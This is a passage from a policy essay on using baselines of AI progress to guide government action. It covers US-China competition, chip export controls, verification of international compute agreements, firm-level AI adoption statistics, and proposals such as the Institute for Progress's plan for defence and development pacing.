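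China might also slow down by choice. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that in 2023 Chinese companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules and processed the first approvals. Beijing was mainly concerned about political content, but Sheehan thinks the same regulatory process could deal with cyberattacks. The 2023 delay shows that the Chinese government can hold up its companies' releases, but not that it would limit their research.

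Racing ahead does less to preserve a lead if American companies cannot protect their models. The AI Futures Project notes that these companies' security is far from good enough to stop a foreign government, so China could obtain a superhuman model soon after an American company trained one. Slower progress with better security might leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most.

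### Export controls

The other way to gain time is to slow the rival. The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The Institute for Progress wants tighter controls on both, including equipment from allied countries, to give the United States "more time and leverage" to manage automated research. By the arithmetic above, halving China's compute would add 3.25 months to the American lead, enough to offset halving America's own compute.

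In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a framework to control chips worldwide. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that the framework would have capped exports of computing power to a middle tier of countries and required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The Trump administration dropped the framework that May, and Chinese companies kept renting American chips in other countries' data centres.

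A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires overseas data centres to get a licence before providing a Chinese company with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The evidence suggests the controls impede China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that they make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come a year or more apart if it lost all its overseas computing, and that its next flagship might slip to mid-2027. These are predictions about a rule only a few weeks old. It will also be hard to separate the rule's effect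 from that of the anti-distillation safeguards, though Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the safeguards to affect smaller updates first and the compute limits to affect the large training runs behind flagship models.

The main objection to the controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called them a failure in May 2025 for this reason. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, but there are signs that he is partly right. Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy while it builds up its own industry. Bessent thinks that industry is "probably many years behind". Paul Triolo,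 a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the controls will have delayed China by a few years but produced a competitor that Washington can no longer restrict.

Supporters of the controls have interests too. Anthropic, which calls the controls "incredibly successful", sells models that compete with cheaper ones from the companies they hold back. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's version of a story from a Chinese state newspaper, quotes Chinese experts who see the whole American debate as protectionism. One of them, Ma Jihua, expects that "no company will actually slow down" because each wants only the others to do so.

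A larger lead helps safety only if the government is willing to use it to slow down. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks people fear China for many reasons besides model scores, such as its engineers and abundant electricity, but that neither of these is likely to change the outcome of a slowdown. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and extra electricity is little use without advanced chips. A government could guard against postponing a slowdown forever by stating in advance what lead it would consider sufficient and how it would measure that lead.

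### Talks with China and the G20

An international agreement could allow a much longer slowdown than a lead can. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could slow down alone for at most about a year, but that an agreement could last for years or even decades.

So far the US and Chinese governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They announced this after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where China's State Council writes "AI".

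Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The agreement he described also doesn't address the pace of development. Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

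Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Congress has not yet passed the federal bills that would require such reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

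Britain is seeking a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI when he hosts their summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the compact's four proposed safeguards: human control of AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent assessment of companies, and public benefit. None of them limits the pace of AI development, though independent assessment would help build the baselines that a limit would need.

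Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the summit, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If the top ECI score keeps rising at its recent rate, it will be about 15 points higher by the summit, nearly as large an increase as between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Trump opposes global regulation, and the G20's existing AI principles, from 2019, are not binding. Turobov (2025) is more hopeful about the G20's record. In *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, he reports that none of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 describes AI as a race, even though the members were quarrelling about much else.

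### Verification between states

Neither the United States nor China would slow down for long without checking that the other had too. If both agreed to limit research compute, and American labs had 16 times as much as Chinese ones, the American labs could hide a sixteenth of theirs and run a secret programme with as much compute as all Chinese labs combined. China would therefore want very thorough checks on American companies, and the United States would want the same in China.

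Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. They could check by timing how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within five thousandths of a second must be less than about 750 kilometres away. This can show that a chip has not left the country, but not what it is being used for.

Inspectors would need access to data centres to check how chips are being used. The AI Futures Project suggests devices that monitor traffic on a data centre's network, and modifications that would allow chips to run existing models but not train new ones. Within one country, auditors and software checks may be enough, because a company is unlikely to tamper with its own hardware. A government has the means to tamper with hardware, or to interfere with the equipment before it is installed. Inspectors would also have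 to avoid exposing customers' data or revealing one country's methods to the other.

Much of this technology still has to be developed. Fist and colleagues recommend that the United States build a data centre designed to be fully verifiable, and that DARPA and the National Science Foundation fund research on verification. They also want intelligence agencies to learn to monitor other countries' compute without their cooperation. That would help them find chips a government never declared, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute". It would also improve estimates of the American lead, even without an agreement.

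According to the AI Futures Project, if the two governments wanted to stop before these tools existed, they might have to shut down most of their AI chips. Hospitals and businesses would then lose the AI they already use, which they could keep under the simplest domestic pause.

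## Ways to speed up development and adoption

A baseline can also show that AI is advancing or spreading more slowly than a government would like. Officials then have to work out which of four shortfalls they face, because each calls for different tools.

| Shortfall | Reading that would show it | Tools that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier progress is below trend | New record scores well under the projection | Research grants, computing, electricity |
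| A country is behind its rivals | A lag that grows, in models or in their use | Public computing, access to foreign models, export controls |
| Firms are slow to adopt existing AI | Use below what firms themselves expected, or no effect on output | Training, government purchasing, clearer or later rules |
| Defences or safety research are behind capability | Repairing a weakness takes longer than the means of exploiting it take to spread | Prizes, grants, early access for defenders |

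A stall at the frontier is harder to spot than a surge, because a disappointing model sets no record. During the longest wait between records in Epoch's data, the trend line rose about four ECI points, so a record that was on trend when it was set would be about four points below the line by the end of the wait. Officials should compare each new record with the projection for its release date, and worry about a wait between records only once it has lasted longer than earlier ones.

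Even a confirmed stall in AI progress would be a weak reason to subsidise frontier training. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* puts big technology companies' planned spending on AI infrastructure at $5 trillion by 2030, or roughly $1 trillion a year. A government that added $1 billion a year would raise that total by about 0.1%. If progress had stalled because researchers needed a new method, grants for neglected research would probably achieve more.

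A country behind its rivals in AI may have no frontier company to subsidise. It should at least measure how far behind it is before it spends money. Britain and the United States did not do this when they responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

The main official baseline for AI adoption in the United States is a Census Bureau survey. Every two weeks, the bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% did so from December 2025 to May 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) reports that the share rose from about 18% in November to about 22% by July. At that pace, half of American firms would use AI by early 2031, though adoption seldom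 grows at a steady pace for that long.

Adoption varies widely by firm size and sector. In May, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, as did about 40% of firms in the information sector, but only about 14% of retailers. Many adopters also make limited use of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, found that 57% of adopting firms used it in three business functions or fewer.

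A change in the survey's definitions can look like a change in adoption. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out uses such as customer emails. Under that wording, adoption rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group in Washington. The first results under the new wording put it at 17.3%. Joining the two series would show a sharp rise that autumn, mostly caused by the new question.

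Comparisons between countries have the same problem. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of European firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, which would put Europe far ahead of the old American figure. But the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that the European survey asks about eight specific technologies, while the American one asks a single general question and may miss much of the use that the European survey counts. A minister could start or cancel a programme because of a gap that comes only from the way the two surveys ask about AI.

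The unit matters as much as the wording. These estimates all describe American adoption around the end of 2025.

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Workers whose employer has adopted AI | 78% |

The first and last two estimates come from a comparison by the Federal Reserve (2026). TechInformed reports that the Fed's staff attribute the spread partly to how much use counts as adoption and partly to what each respondent knows. An executive may not know what employees are doing, and people may exaggerate their use of a fashionable tool. The estimates can also rise at different rates. In a Gallup poll described in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), the share of employees who said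 their organisation had adopted AI rose from 41% to 47% in one quarter, while the Census figure rose four points in eight months.

Officials need an expected level of adoption to judge whether actual adoption is slow. The Census Bureau provides one by asking firms whether they expect to use AI in six months. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that these forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average. Adoption was at first below expectations, then above them, and has recently been close to them. According to TechInformed, just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to be using AI by the second quarter of 2026, and just over 21% were. By this standard, American adoption is on schedule, so there is no shortfall that a subsidy would need to correct.

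Other evidence from only months earlier pointed the opposite way. Mint, published before most of the 2026 data existed, reported that AI use had fallen at the largest businesses and that, in one survey, the share of Americans using generative AI at work had dropped from 46% to 37% between June and September 2025. Firms' use then rose through the first half of 2026. If a government had started an emergency adoption programme in January, it would have looked like a success, even though nobody could have shown that it caused any of the rise.

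### From use to output

A firm that uses AI does not necessarily produce more. McKinsey, which advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,719 people at firms around the world in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes) to AI. That share was about the same as a year before, while the share of large companies using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40%. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive.

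The unchanged 37% figure is weaker evidence of stagnation than it seems, because a company whose gain grew from 1% of profit to 4% would count the same in both years. But large gains do not seem to be spreading either, since the share of companies that credited AI with at least 5% of profit and called its effect significant also stayed at about 6%.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that the gains from AI coding tools shrink between writing code and releasing software. The study followed more than 100,000 software developers and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool up to autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to code) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more software. The study also found that the number of new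 apps rose across four app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps did not.

They explain the pattern by how poorly AI's output substitutes for the human work that follows, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output is

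(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the work AI supplies and *H* is human effort at the next stage, both starting at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Doubling it again adds only about 3.5%, and even unlimited AI work could never raise output by more than 26% in total. After the first doubling, though, a 25% increase in human capacity would add another 21%.

A government facing this bottleneck would do more for output by helping firms review AI's work, redesign jobs around it or train staff than by subsidising frontier training, which would bring little gain. Tran describes workforce agencies in the upper Midwest using grants to provide such help, and suggests the greatest need may be basic training for businesses still experimenting with AI. Cheaper computing would also help some firms, since about 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had constrained their use of AI.

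The model's human stages are fixed, however, and a better AI might take over the reviewing. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects on developers followed the timing of major model launches, so frontier progress reaches users. They warn that their data exclude software that companies build for internal use, and that other industries may differ from software.

Governments don't need to fix every case of slow adoption. According to *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026), most firms that don't use AI say it does not apply to their operations. Some are probably mistaken, and an adviser could show them how similar firms use it. But paying a firm to use AI when it has good reason not to would raise the adoption figure without raising output.

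### What governments have tried

Most recent efforts to promote AI have started without any measurement of its progress. In January 2025 the British government accepted a recommendation to expand its public computing for AI researchers twentyfold by 2030, and that June it promised about £1 billion towards the expansion. The reason was how much computing researchers were expected to need, compared with what Britain already had. A baseline for the world's computing would have made the target look less ambitious. Twentyfold growth in five years is about 1.8-fold a year, while the global stock of AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year. If that continued for five years, Britain's public computing would end up with a twentieth of its original share of the global stock. The target may still be right for university research, but it would not keep academics close to the frontier.

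In January 2023, a US federal task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years to build a national public computing resource, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot a year later. The task force argued that universities could not afford the computing that companies could. The ECI would not show this gap in who can do research.

Faster permits and grid connections help anyone building data centres. An executive order of July 2025 told US agencies to speed up approval of projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or at least $500 million of investment. The administration released it with an AI strategy called *Winning the Race*, so it gave rivalry as the reason for the timing and was not responding to a measured lag. IFP also wants Congress to secure enough electricity and make data centres easier to build. A useful baseline would be how long finished buildings or purchased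 chips wait for power. If they wait for months, faster connections would speed up AI more than extra money for chips.

Governments can also promote AI by buying it. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply US federal agencies with AI for a year for a token $1. The deals were meant to spread AI through the government, but its use there was already growing quickly. The Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before. Without a projection of AI use made before the deals, officials cannot tell how much of any later growth the low price caused.

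Prizes suit problems where judges can recognise a solution. DARPA ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software, and awarded $8.5 million to the top three teams in August 2025. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. DARPA acted because so much vital infrastructure depends on open-source code, which nobody is paid to secure. No trigger started the contest, but repeating it every year with new flaws would give governments a baseline for defence, which they lack.

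Finally, a government can loosen rules or delay them. In July 2026 the European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Those duties will now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned, or from August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies would need were not ready. It had first proposed that the duties start once the standards arrived, and by the new dates at the latest, but the final law fixes the dates.

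The Commission therefore based the delay on regulators' readiness, a sensible measure, but it did not show that the duties were holding adoption below an expected level. It also did not adjust for AI progress during the wait. At Epoch's rate, the frontier will rise by about 19 ECI points in 16 months, more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the standards could be out of date soon after the duties begin.

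### The Institute for Progress's plan

IFP's August report tries to combine promotion with restraint. Fist and colleagues set five tests for any measure the US government adopts now:

- It should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the diffusion of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous.
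- It should not systematically disadvantage cautious companies and countries.
- It should not create a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

The tests mainly guard against clumsy restrictions, but they also help in comparing the policies above. A prize for repairing software does well because secure software is useful whatever happens to AI research. A subsidy for large training runs would do badly on the fourth test because the company that trained fastest would receive the most money. Postponing the rules for high-risk systems should speed adoption, but it benefits careless employers as much as careful ones.

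The plan's central proposal is to pace development by giving companies that pass a danger threshold incentives to move resources away from the riskiest automated research. They could use those resources to serve more customers, build applications such as AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins), or work on safety and defence. IFP does not think the evidence justifies such a shift today, but it wants CAISI to write guidelines in advance, including on how to move the researchers and keep the companies commercially viable.

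Larsen and Dean's example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. Moving 19 percentage points from research to customers would double the compute for customers and cut research's share to 45%. If the company's total compute grew 3.3-fold a year, research compute would return to its old level in about three and a half months. Customers would gain a lot for a fairly short delay in research, provided they wanted the extra capacity. Firms held back by cost might use it, but those held back by a shortage of reviewers would not. Staff are harder to move than chips, because someone who designs training runs may be of little use to a hospital installing software.

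The case for promoting defence is stronger, and IFP does use a baseline to set a deadline for it. It estimates that Chinese models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier by about eight months. In August, it therefore expected that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. If repairing a weakness takes longer than the lag, attackers will be able to exploit it before it is fixed.

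Operation Patchlight, a three-year programme proposed by IFP, would give the defenders of critical infrastructure free computing and AI tools to find and repair flaws in open-source code. IFP estimates that AI's skill at cyberattack doubles about every five months. At that rate, it would double about seven times during the programme, which would therefore have to repair the most exposed systems within months and keep returning to them. IFP also proposes using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into the programming language Rust before 2030, because Rust rules out whole classes of flaw.

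Biological defences take longer because they need factories and equipment as well as information. IFP wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system that sequences genetic material from travellers, wastewater and patients to detect unknown pathogens. It acknowledges that, as of mid-2025, researchers had measured no significant benefit from AI to novices attempting dangerous biological work. The system is still worth starting without a trigger, because a government that waited for clear evidence of that benefit could start too late, and because the system would also detect natural outbreaks.

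### Objections to promotion

Measures that speed up AI development can be as hard to reverse as those that slow it. A government can end a subsidy, but the data centre it paid for will run for years, and the owner and local workforce will lobby for another subsidy. Officials can limit this by choosing measures that expire, such as fixed-term computing credits or a one-time prize, but expiry dates only partly solve the problem. A $1 contract ends after a year, but by then the agency may have organised its work around the product and have to pay whatever the supplier asks. The EU's new dates are also fixed, but companies that have seen one postponement will expect another.

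Promotion may also intensify a race, since rivals can see the spending but not the reasons for it. This objection is strongest against subsidies for frontier training and its power supply, and much weaker against teaching small firms to use AI or sequencing wastewater, which threaten nobody. IFP would accept some rivalry for the sake of a larger American lead, but the permitting order doesn't commit the government to using that lead to develop AI more cautiously.

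The most serious objection is that promoting a technology may speed up the dangers it is supposed to offset. A tool that finds software flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders. Letting defenders use it first can give them an advantage, because they can repair a flaw before others find it. Fist and colleagues doubt that early access would work as well in biology, where nobody can immunize the population against an unknown virus.

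A less obvious drawback of diffusion is that revenue from customers funds frontier research. Mint cites an estimate by the bank JPMorgan Chase that AI companies will need about $650 billion a year in revenue to justify their infrastructure, up from about $50 billion. A successful adoption policy would help them earn it, and part of the money would pay for the next generation of models. IFP's threshold is meant to address this by giving companies a reason to spend less on the riskiest research beyond that point. But the United States already has policies to promote adoption and has not set a threshold. Until it does, faster diffusion will tend to speed up frontier research too.
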